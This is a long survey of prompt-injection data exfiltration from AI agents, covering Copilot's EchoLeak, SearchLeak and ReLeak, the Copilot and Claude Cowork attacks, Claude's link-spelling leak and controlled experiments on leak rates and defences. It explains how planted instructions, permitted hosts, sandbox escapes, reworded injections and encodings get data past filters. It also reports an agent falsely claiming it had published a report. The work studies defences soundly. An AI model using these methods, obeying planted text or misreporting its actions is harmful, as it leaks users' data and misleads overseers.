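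The list thus controls only the first server that receives the data. To be safe, it has to exclude every host that can be made to forward a request or store it where an attacker can read it. Other companies have made similar mistakes. Willison describes an attack on the email program Superhuman, whose list allowed Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, which can save data sent to it in a web address, so the attacker created a form. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers from Noma registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and then prevented its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

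According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft started repairs in April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May. SC Media reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia does not say which of the barriers Microsoft changed.

Ravia argues that defenders should look for cases where an outsider's message causes the model to use data that the outsider has no right to see, which is a more specific sign than "malicious text". Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, and it is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Aim sold a product based on this idea. That July, Microsoft (2025) described its own approach, which combined injection detectors, markings around untrusted text, requests for user consent and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Deterministic blocking uses fixed rules that don't depend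 on a model's judgement. These rules are reliable against the methods they cover, but someone has to discover each method first.

### SearchLeak: one click and a search engine

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed an attack that again used an image and a permitted host. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the address of Copilot's enterprise search page can include the text of a search, and that Copilot treated this text as an instruction. An attacker could write the instruction into a link and send it to an employee. The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, so tools that block suspicious links let it through. One click made Copilot search the employee's mailbox and put what it found in an image address. The demonstration stole the title of an email, which can contain a login code.

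The injected text reached the model as the employee's own request. Training the model to follow its user's instructions and ignore those in documents would not have helped, because nothing in the input showed that someone else had written the text.

Microsoft's safeguard against dangerous output wrapped Copilot's answer in a block that the browser would show as plain text. But Copilot's answers appear on the page while the model is still writing them, and the wrapping happened only at the end. The browser requested the image as soon as its code appeared, which sent the data out before the safeguard took effect. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

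The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted hosts. Bing lets people search with an image by entering its address, which Bing's servers then fetch. Here the address belonged to the attacker and contained the stolen text. Bing played the same role as Teams in EchoLeak, and it was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025.

TechRadar reported that Microsoft had patched the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, earlier in June. Taler doesn't say how Microsoft fixed it, but notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the request in the link, the late safeguard and Bing's fetching of supplied addresses. Removing any one would have stopped SearchLeak but left the other two open to other attacks. Taler recommends cleaning the output as the page displays it, and reviewing every permitted host that fetches addresses supplied by users.

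### Copilot Cowork: a message to yourself

Copilot Cowork is a version of Copilot that carries out longer tasks with its user's permissions. Unlike the chat in EchoLeak, it has tools for sending email and posting in Teams. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks for permission before doing either. But in May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork sent messages without asking if the only recipient was the user, and that the user had no setting to change this.

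A message sent only to the user can still leak data, because email and Teams messages can contain images from outside websites, which load when the message is opened. In the security company's demonstration, Cowork followed planted instructions to fetch download links for the user's files and put them in image addresses in a Teams message. The links were pre-authenticated, so anyone who had one could download the file without logging in. When the user opened the message, loading the images sent the links to the attacker. In the inequality $s(r) > a(w)$, the audience of this write therefore included the attacker, although the message was addressed only to the user.

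The instructions came from a skill, a file that tells an agent how to do a particular task. Users often download skills from the internet. The attack needed more from its victim than EchoLeak did, because the user had to upload the skill, ask for a review of the week's work and open the message. Five of the file's 81 lines were malicious. The attack worked in all five trials, a small number but enough to rule out a rare accident. The trials used Anthropic's models, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 leaked more documents than the model Cowork chose automatically because it searched more thoroughly for recent work.

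PromptArmor described the problem as a risk in the product's design and reported no fix from Microsoft. It suggested that administrators limit what each user can access or block file downloads from SharePoint. Blocking downloads would make the stolen links useless, but employees could then view the files only in a browser and could not print them or open them in Word or Excel.

### Leaks from inside the sandbox

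Copilot and Cowork can also run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no access to outside servers. Three groups found ways out of Microsoft's sandboxes in 2026.

One of these involved Cowork's system for moving files in and out of the sandbox. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* explains that a service outside the sandbox fetched files from addresses it was given. A malicious program bundled with a skill could use this service to fetch a file of commands from the attacker's server, then run them, for example to list the user's email. The program then sent out the results by asking the service to fetch another address with the results written into it. Cowork's stop button didn't help, because it ended the agent's turn but not background programs. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed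 a fix on 19 August.

Once the skill's program was running, this attack didn't require the model to obey planted text, so an injection classifier or a better-trained model would have helped little at that stage. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, achieved similar control starting from a malicious document. After the user asked Copilot about the document, the attacker could send further prompts, read Copilot's replies and decide what to ask next. The attacker therefore didn't have to guess in advance which files were worth stealing.

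### ReLeak: three more routes from one email

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. The same team had found EchoLeak at Aim Security, which Cato Networks later bought. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the new attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three start with an email that the employee never opens, but that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. The confidential read is again Copilot's search through material that the employee is allowed to see.

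| Route | External write | What the employee does | Microsoft's patch in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (CVE-2026-124115) | The browser loads an image through Bing, which contacts the attacker's server | Asks Copilot a question and receives the answer | 15 November |
| Generated file (CVE-2026-124132) | Microsoft's servers process a new document and follow a link in it | Asks Copilot a question | 11 November |
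| Code (CVE-2026-78501) | A program in the sandbox contacts the attacker's server directly | Asks Copilot a question | 17 September |

The image route is similar to SearchLeak but doesn't need a click. Both used Bing to pass on the data, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on the disclosure.

In the file route, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in its address. OneDrive and SharePoint process new files in the background, and this processing sent the data out. Antipov reports that the leak occurred one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A monitor that covered only the conversation would have missed it, as would an employee who checked the answer carefully.

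The code route used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs. Microsoft promised in its documentation that the interpreter's sandbox had no network traffic in either direction, but Cato got around the restriction. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools can use the same interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

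Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches each patch to its route and notes that Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers. It also knew of no use of the attacks outside its own research, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer.

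That is reassuring but not conclusive, because these leaks are hard to notice. In the image route, the employee's browser connects to Bing, which is not unusual, and Microsoft's servers connect to the attacker. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) suggests that investigators would have to match outside emails with Copilot's searches, the image addresses in its answers and the requests that followed.

### Writes that nobody granted

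In 2025, Copilot's chat had permission to read many things but no permission to send anything to strangers. Data could still leave through the software around the model, because the browser loaded images, Teams fetched pages, and Bing looked up pictures. By late 2026, document processing and the code sandbox had added more routes. Cowork did have tools for sending messages, but even there the data left through an image in a message that the attacker never received.

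These features do ordinary things that people expect, such as showing pictures in an answer or delivering a spreadsheet they asked for. The engineers who built Bing's image search had no reason to consider what would happen if a model with access to a company's mail wrote an image's address.

To find a product's external writes, reviewers therefore have to trace the model's output through every program that handles it, including those that run after the conversation, and check whether any of them will contact an address in the text. Asking the user to approve each message doesn't replace this check, because the user approves the message and its recipient but not the requests the message will trigger when someone opens it.

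### Too little progress?

Faisal quotes the conclusion of Cato's researchers that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI and benefits from that view. Microsoft fixed all three ReLeak routes, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the flaw in Cowork's file service. It made the fixes centrally, which protected every customer at once, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of these attacks before the fixes. Some of the later leaks went through new Copilot features that attackers could not have used in early 2025.

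The record is weaker on the underlying problem. In 2025, an attacker could steal data by sending an email that nobody opened, and this was still possible in the summer of 2026. Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks. The image and file routes stayed open for roughly twelve weeks or more after Cato reported them. Microsoft closed every known route except the messages that Cowork sends to its own user, for which PromptArmor could offer only workarounds.

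Bing is the clearest evidence for Cato's charge. It was on the list of permitted image hosts in 2025, Varonis used it to pass on stolen data in SearchLeak, and Cato reported a similar route within weeks of Microsoft's June patch. Microsoft may have fixed a different part of SearchLeak, such as the request hidden in the link, which would have been enough to stop that attack. But Taler had publicly described the general weakness of permitting hosts that fetch other addresses, and Bing remained usable in this way until November.

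New routes may also become easier to find. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Defenders can use the same method, but they have to find every route because an attacker needs only one.

Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. For Copilot, that would mean preventing any program from automatically contacting an address the model wrote after reading confidential material. This rule would cover images, documents and messages without anyone having to discover each route first, though the code sandbox would still need a separate barrier. It would also remove pictures from some answers and previews from some links in generated files. Anthropic has tried a related restriction in Claude's web tools, which limit the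 addresses the model may visit.

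## Claude's web tools, 2025–2026: limits on where an agent may send data

An agent that reads the web for its user has to contact servers that strangers own, so its maker can't block all outgoing requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, instead limits which addresses Claude may request. Other products limit the domains (named sites such as example.com) that an agent may contact. Neither limit requires the model to recognise an attack, but researchers have found gaps in both.

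### Why fetching a page is also a write

To fetch a page, an agent's software sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The server's owner can therefore read anything written into an address, even if no page exists there. In the inequality $s(r) > a(w)$, a fetch from a server that anyone might own counts as a write with $a(w)$ = public, although most people would call it reading.

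In October 2025, the security team at the browser company Brave demonstrated this attack on Fellou, a browser with a built-in AI agent. According to Willison, the team told Fellou to visit a page with planted instructions. Fellou then opened the user's Gmail, read the title of a recent email, and sent that title to another site by including it in a URL it requested.

### The rule against composing addresses

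Anthropic released a web fetch tool for developers in September 2025 with a rule limiting where Claude could send data. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in a user's message, in an earlier search or fetch result, or in the result of a tool that the developer runs. Software outside the model enforces the rule.

An attacker's page might contain an instruction to add the name of the user's employer to the end of a web address and visit the result. The attacker doesn't know the employer, so the finished address can't be on the page. The user hasn't typed it and no search has returned it, so the model would have to compose it, and the software refuses addresses that the model composed. In *The Memory Heist* (2026), the developer Ayush Paul describes asking Claude to visit an address on a test server that ended in the user's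 name. The request failed.

The rule works only if the model can't put an address of its own in one of the accepted places. Anthropic doesn't accept addresses from its code execution tools, presumably because the model could run a program that prints an address and then fetch it. A developer's own tool could allow the same thing if it repeats text the model gave it. Anthropic now offers a setting that rejects addresses found only in the results of such tools.

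User messages are also not fully trustworthy because, as Willison points out, many applications paste outside text into them. An attacker can even write the whole message. CPO Magazine's *Claude “Claudy Day” Attack Chain Leverages Vulnerability in Search Results* describes a link that opened Claude with a prefilled message containing an invisible injection. Under Anthropic's rule, any address in that message would count as the user's own, though the attacker would still have to write it before learning the secret.

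Anthropic warned that some risk remained and advised developers not to use the tool where Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data.

### Spelling out a name with links

In July 2026, Paul showed that an agent can leak data by choosing among addresses that an attacker has prepared, without composing any itself. The target was the ordinary Claude chat assistant, which receives a summary of the user's recent conversations at the start of each new one and can search the older ones. The assistant could also follow links on pages it had already fetched.

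Paul built a site whose home page linked to one page for each letter of the alphabet. The page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab", "ac" and so on, and the server generated further pages as Claude reached them. The software allowed each request because the address had appeared as a link on a page Claude had already fetched. But Claude followed the links that spelled the name in its memory, so the server's log of the ten requests after the home page spelled out "ayush-paul".

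The amount of information in such choices is easy to calculate. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If each page offers $n$ links and the agent makes $k$ choices, the choices can carry up to

$$k \log_2 n \text{ bits}.$$

One choice among 26 links carries $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. Ten choices carry about 47 bits, which is enough to pick out any one of the $26^{10}$, or about 141 trillion, possible strings of ten letters. (Paul's site later added a 27th link for the hyphen, which raises each choice to about 4.75 bits.)

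Developers can cap the number of fetches, though Anthropic's tool has no cap by default. On a site like this, a cap of five would allow the home page and only four letters. But an attacker could put 676 links on each page, one for every pair of letters, so that the same four fetches would spell eight letters.

Even with this gap, the rule made leaks much slower. The tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the model could freely choose 200 of them from an alphabet of 64, a single request would carry 1,200 bits, about 250 times as much as one choice among 26 links. Paul's method would take 10,000 requests to copy out a contract of 10,000 letters, but only a few for a password or a login code. The rule therefore protected short secrets least, and those are often the most useful to a thief.

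Paul still had to get Claude to cooperate. Simple injections worked unreliably, and a cover story about a loyalty scheme seemed too contrived. Paul then made the site look like a coffee shop protected by Cloudflare, which screens visitors for many websites. A fake security check told AI assistants to identify their user by browsing to the user's name. The server showed this text only to visitors that announced themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would not have seen it. Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and home town, and nothing in its reply revealed the leak.

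Willison reports that Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links found in the pages it fetches. Search results still offer a choice of links, but an attacker would have to get several pages into the same results to use it, and choosing one of four such pages would send only two bits of data. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

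The fix makes Claude's tool less useful to ordinary users. The tool can no longer follow a link from a manual's table of contents to a chapter, or from a news site's front page to an article, unless a search returns the linked address or the user pastes it in.

### Claude Cowork: a permitted domain and a stranger's account

A simpler limit is a domain allowlist, where software blocks an agent from contacting any domain not on the list. Anthropic offers this as an option in its fetch tool. Willison considers it much stronger than the rule about addresses, provided that none of the listed domains can pass data to an attacker. An attack on Claude Cowork in January 2026 showed how hard it is to meet that condition.

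Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works on files in a folder the user selects. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. The virtual machine could reach only a few domains. Software uses Anthropic's services through one of these, api.anthropic.com, and Cowork can't function without it.

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack through this domain:

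1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file from the internet that is supposed to teach Claude a skill. It contains instructions in tiny white type on a white background.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with this skill.
4. Following the hidden instructions, Cowork uploads the largest file to Anthropic's file storage. It identifies itself with a key that the attacker put in the instructions, so the file goes into the attacker's account.

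Nobody had to approve the upload. The stolen file, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, which resists injections better.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported this route to Anthropic in October 2025 for Claude's code execution feature, before Cowork existed. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025), Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, but said five days after he filed it that closing it had been a mistake.

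Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, allowed the upload because its destination was approved. The allowlist included api.anthropic.com, which permitted uploads to any Anthropic account, including an attacker's. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now treats each entry as a "capability grant", because listing a domain permits everything that anyone can do there.

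To fix this, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes a request to Anthropic's services only if the request carries the token that Cowork received for that session, so an upload with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an address on the sender's behalf, since Teams and Bing passed on data from Copilot through such fetches. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's software.

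### Other lists with a way out

Google's programming tool Antigravity had a more obvious gap. Its agent could browse only listed domains, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive. Willison describes a demonstration from November 2025 in which a web page with instructions in one-pixel type made the agent collect cloud credentials and code and send them to webhook.site. The tool's settings barred the agent from opening the credentials file directly, so it read the file with a shell command. Google had listed data exfiltration as a known issue that it was working on.

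The flaw in Superhuman's list of allowed domains let an attacker collect data through Google Forms, exposing the content of dozens of emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman had a reason to allow Google's document site, as Anthropic did to allow api.anthropic.com, and both domains are reputable. But strangers can open accounts at both, so people other than the domain's owner can read data sent there.

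Shortening the list of allowed domains helps with a domain like webhook.site, which few agents need. When an agent needs a domain that an attacker can also use, software has to inspect more of the request than its destination, as Anthropic's new proxy does when it checks the session token.

### Approved destination, unapproved contents

Even if the approved service has only one account and no attacker can redirect the data, a secret may still go to a service that should not have it. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied this in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, using a coding agent that sends status reports to an approved service. Text planted in the agent's working files or tool results was meant to make it do harm, in some tasks by adding a secret to what it sent to that service.

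Singh and Srinivasa tested three controls on the agent, which ran on a local copy of Gemma, an open model from Google. A guard checked each proposed tool call, including the destination of any request but not its contents. A sandbox cut the agent's tools off from the network and protected certain files. A mediator outside the sandbox sent the requests the guard had approved, so legitimate reports could still get out. One configuration also blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets.

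The pilot had 110 runs and a larger set of tasks had 300, with each task run twice per configuration. "Harm" meant that the secret reached a server, the agent contacted a forbidden server, or a protected file changed. The researchers measured harm from what the servers received and how the files changed, not from the controls' own logs.

| Controls | Harm, pilot | Normal tasks done, pilot | Harm, larger set | Normal tasks done, larger set |
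|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm, but in the larger set it also blocked all 12 runs of normal tasks that needed the network. Adding the mediator restored those tasks but also allowed four harmful runs, all of which leaked secrets to the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", where the payload is what the request carries.

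The line check looked perfect in the pilot but failed in the larger set. In one task, the agent sent the secret value without the variable name that preceded it in the file, so no complete line matched. In a separate study of 72 runs, the check also missed both attacks in which the agent encoded the secret in base64, a standard way to rewrite data in other characters. GitHub's secret scanner has a related limit because it also looks for text in forms that someone has anticipated.

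Another configuration in that study replaced the line check with a rule that blocked all web requests and shell commands after the agent read a sensitive file. The rule is similar to the high-water mark that Schneider and colleagues use. It stopped the leaks, but it also blocked all ten requests and commands that the agent attempted after such reads in normal tasks.

Singh and Srinivasa then tried listing the permitted messages. The mediator would send only a fixed status message, with or without an encoded copy of one public document. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the agent had written a line break as the characters "\n". After all four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published the report. When the researchers accepted different ways of writing the same message, both legitimate reports got through and both attacks still failed. However,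 this works only for an agent that has one fixed thing to say, since nobody could list every acceptable reply to a customer in advance.

These experiments were small and used one model, the researchers wrote the tasks, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences. They show that such leaks happen, but the percentages may not carry over to other agents.

### OpenAI's link checks and Lockdown Mode

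OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address of a link in ChatGPT is already public, using a web index compiled separately from users' conversations. *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents* explains that an address known independently of a conversation is much less likely to contain data from it. If the index lacks an address, ChatGPT doesn't load it automatically. Gend's *AI agent link safety* reports that the user may then see a warning that the link could include information from the conversation, with an option to open it anyway.

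This lets an agent follow links between established public pages, which Claude's tool did not allow. It should also have hampered Paul's site, since the server generated most of its pages on request and an index would be unlikely to contain them. An agent's choice between two public pages can still reveal a little information. New pages and documents shared by private link tend to fail the check even when harmless.

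OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the wider system, Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent.

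People can decide better when they see the actual data than when they see only a request for permission. But confirmations lose their value if they appear too often. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode, which involves no such judgement. Unlike GitHub's mode of the same name, which hides strangers' text from the agent, it restricts what data can leave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Someone running a site like Paul's would learn nothing, because the agent's choices among the links would never reach the site's server.

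Users of Lockdown Mode lose live web pages and some other features entirely, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* reports that OpenAI has since begun offering it on personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI cautions that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

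### What the limits are worth

The best argument for limiting destinations is that the limit still works when the model has been completely fooled. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. As in SearchLeak, the model received the instruction as the user's own. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

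How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's job. A short allowlist works well for a coding agent that downloads packages from two known sites, as long as strangers can't receive data through those sites. It would restrict a research assistant much more, because a research assistant needs pages that nobody could have listed in advance. The tests used by Anthropic and OpenAI suit that job better, since both leave most of the web readable and sharply reduce how much an attacker can learn from each request.

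Limits on destinations don't help when the attacker is the approved recipient, like the customer who wrote the Supabase support ticket. To keep the access tokens out of that ticket while still allowing replies, software would have to track that the tokens came from a table the customer can't read.

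## Experiments on how often injected agents leak secrets

The researchers who attacked GitHub's server, Copilot and Claude showed that an agent could leak data, but most gave no success rate. Laboratory experiments measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instructions. This rate depends so heavily on the attacker's wording that a single figure for a model can be badly misleading.

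### An agent with one secret

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested a simple agent. It receives a policy, a task such as summarising a web page, a secret token and the text of the page. The policy forbids the agent to show the token to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted server. The agent then takes a single action, either finishing with a reply or posting data to an address. The attacker controls only the page and doesn't know the token. The token is in the context from the start, so the confidential read has in effect already happened, and the posting tool supplies the external write.

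The token was fake, and the posting tool only recorded what the agent tried to send. The task never required the token, so it counted as leaked if it appeared in a reply or in a request to another server. Each trial used a clean page and a poisoned one. The attack succeeded only if the agent did not leak the token with the clean page but did with the poisoned one.

Rahman and Kim first tried ten common kinds of injection, including direct commands, text hidden in the page's code, fake search results, encoded instructions and appeals to urgency. OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked the token in none of 200 trials, so these tests alone would have made it look safe. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10% of trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%.

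### The same leak in other words

The researchers then rewrote one of the ten attacks to disguise the page's request for a secret. Some versions presented the token as a routine part of the request, such as a checksum for the summary or a configuration value. Others gave the attacker's server a name that resembled the trusted one. An agent that followed the instructions in any version would still send the token to the attacker.

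GPT-4o leaked the token in every trial with both the checksum version and the configuration version. It leaked in 70% of trials with one of the look-alike server names, and wrote in its notes that it was posting to "the trusted collector". Rewording also raised the leak rate sharply on four of the other five models. The rate for Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 22% to 86%. The fifth model, Mistral 7B, leaked in about a quarter of trials with or without rewording.

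The configuration version of the injection always worked on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o mini, while a version that presented the token as a login field worked on GPT-4o mini 85% of the time and never on GPT-4o. An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses would therefore have to try several versions.

Small changes in phrasing also affected how often the attacks succeeded. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of the checksum attack and ran each ten times on GPT-4o. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. For five paraphrases of the configuration attack, the rates ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 14%, although the original had worked every time.

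### Where the 96% comes from

Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tries three wordings of the checksum attack will succeed about 96% of the time. Three independent tries at the mean rate would give a lower figure:

$$1 - (1 - 0.52)^3 \approx 0.89.$$

The difference arises because their attacker picks three different wordings out of the five. Success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0% for the five wordings fit all the published figures. There are ten ways to choose three wordings from five. Nine of them include at least one wording that always works. The tenth consists of the 60% wording and the two that never work, so it succeeds 60% of the time. The average is

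$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.6}{10} = 0.96.$$

Independent tries can repeat a wording that has already failed, but this attacker uses a new one each time. The attacker is certain to succeed within four tries, because any four of the five wordings include at least one that always works.

The calculation is sound, but it describes five wordings of an attack, all written by the same two people, who already knew it was among the strongest. For the configuration attack, success rates ranged from 0% to 70% with a mean of 14%, so one paraphrase must have worked 70% of the time and the other four never. Trying three of those five wordings, picked at random, would succeed only 42% of the time.

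Inventing a new attack was harder still. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages that gave other reasons for including the token, and all 130 trials failed. When they instead changed only what the working checksum page called the token and the reason it gave for including it, some versions succeeded up to 60% of the time. An attacker who has one working page can therefore adapt it with little effort, and can also copy one someone else has published.

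### Instructions to keep a secret

The confidentiality policy made little difference. GPT-4o leaked the token in 31.9% of reworded-attack trials with the policy and 38.1% without it. Chance could explain this gap, since two runs with the same settings produced 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials each, a difference of eight percentage points. The plain attacks caused no leaks, even without a policy.

Rahman and Kim conclude that the model followed the reworded attacks because they looked like part of its job, not because they persuaded it to break its policy. It ignored text that looked like a stranger's command. This fits the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which the style of a passage influenced the models more than the marker around it.

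A more explicit policy worked much better. When it forbade the agent to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", GPT-4o leaked in none of 120 trials. When the researchers removed "in any form" and named only specific behaviours, GPT-4o leaked in 39 of 80. A defence this sensitive to wording is unreliable, because nobody can tell in advance which other phrasings will get around it.

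The attacker's wording also affected whether the model leaked the token. GPT-4o never leaked it when the page called it a credential, such as an API key, even in the page that otherwise worked. When the page gave the token a neutral name, such as a trace ID, GPT-4o leaked it in 10 of 40 trials. The model seemed to protect the token when the attacker's name for it sounded secret, but an attacker can choose a different name.

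### Passwords and bank balances

An earlier study of a fictional bank found a similar effect with different kinds of data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) extended AgentDojo, a test suite that many injection researchers use. AgentDojo simulates an office with email and files, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 security tests that combine a user task with an attacker's goal. It measures how often the agent completes its tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

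AgentDojo's own security tests covered only a narrow form of leak, in which the agent passes on data from a tool the attacker controls. Alizadeh and colleagues instead tried to steal anything the agent had seen during its task. Their injection posed as an important message from the user and asked the agent to email personal data to an outside address. They tested it on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using the 16 banking user tasks.

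Most models leaked something in about 20% of tests, but the rate depended on what the attacker asked for:

- **Ordinary personal data only**, such as an account balance and an address. This was the most successful request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of tests and Llama 4 in 55%.
- **A password only.** Five of the six models never complied, and Llama 4 was the exception.
- **A password and one other item.** The models often sent the other item and withheld the password. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of 16 tests and Llama 4 in 2 of 16.
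- **A password and two other items.** Most of the models now gave up the password at least occasionally, including some that had refused to send it alone.

The models evidently distinguished sensitive data from other data, probably because of their safety training, but only in a few obvious categories. They also protected the password less when the injection paired it with a harmless request. The owner of the data may consider other things sensitive, such as the salary and project name that leaked in the GitHub demonstration, which resemble the bank balance more than the password.

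The user's task also affected how vulnerable GPT-4o was. When Alizadeh and colleagues added 32 tasks, it was most vulnerable while looking up account information or managing login details. An injected request to fetch and send data looks more natural during such tasks than during a payment.

### Defences against the reworded attacks

Rahman and Kim tested several defences on an agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B. Channel separation puts the web page into a part of the model's input reserved for untrusted text. SecAlign, a published training method, uses examples to teach the model to prefer responses that ignore an injection over responses that obey it. Neither stopped the reworded attacks. The agent leaked in 21% of trials with no defence, 39% with separation and 33% with SecAlign. Separation may have increased leaks, but the researchers ran each condition only once, so the ranking of the three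 conditions is uncertain.

SecAlign did work against the attack it was designed for. When a standard injection told the model to print a fixed phrase, the model without SecAlign training followed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. The SecAlign model resisted an obvious interruption but not a request that looked like part of the task. SecAlign's designers trained it to answer questions about text, not to use tools, so the test with tools was harder than its original one.

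Rahman and Kim then tried filtering what the agent sent. A simple filter blocked requests to untrusted servers that contained the token. Instructions on the attack page could get around it by having the agent encode the token first. On GPT-4o, a set of such attacks succeeded 57% of the time without the filter and 50% with it. A better filter, which decoded the text before checking it, stopped all the encodings its designers had anticipated but missed every leak that used ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code they had deliberately left out.

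Only two defences avoided this race between attacker and filter. One was a destination allowlist, which blocked every request to a server other than the trusted one, whatever the request contained. The other split the agent into a planner, which held the token and chose the action without seeing the web page, and a reader, which summarised the page without access to the token. This split is a simplified version of CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

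| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidentiality policy | GPT-4o | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Channel separation | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Filter for the exact token | GPT-4o, mostly encoded token | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Filter that decodes text first | GPT-4o, unanticipated encodings | 33.3% | 33.3% |
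| Destination allowlist | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

The two zeros follow from the design, as Rahman and Kim point out, so they don't measure how well the defences would work in a real product. The experiment has one trusted server, which no attacker can read, but the attacker in the Claude Cowork case had an account at the approved destination. The planner and reader still completed nine of ten ordinary tasks, though summarising a page is easy because the plan doesn't depend on the page's contents.

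An agent that takes only one action also can't split a secret across several requests or try again after a refusal. Those tactics would make leaks harder to filter, so the results may overstate how well the filters work.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested defences, using the bank and GPT-4o. Two of them looked perfect on AgentDojo's 16 tasks but not on the larger set of 48, which added the 32 new ones:

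| Defence | Attack success, 16 tasks | Normal tasks done | Attack success, 48 tasks | Normal tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
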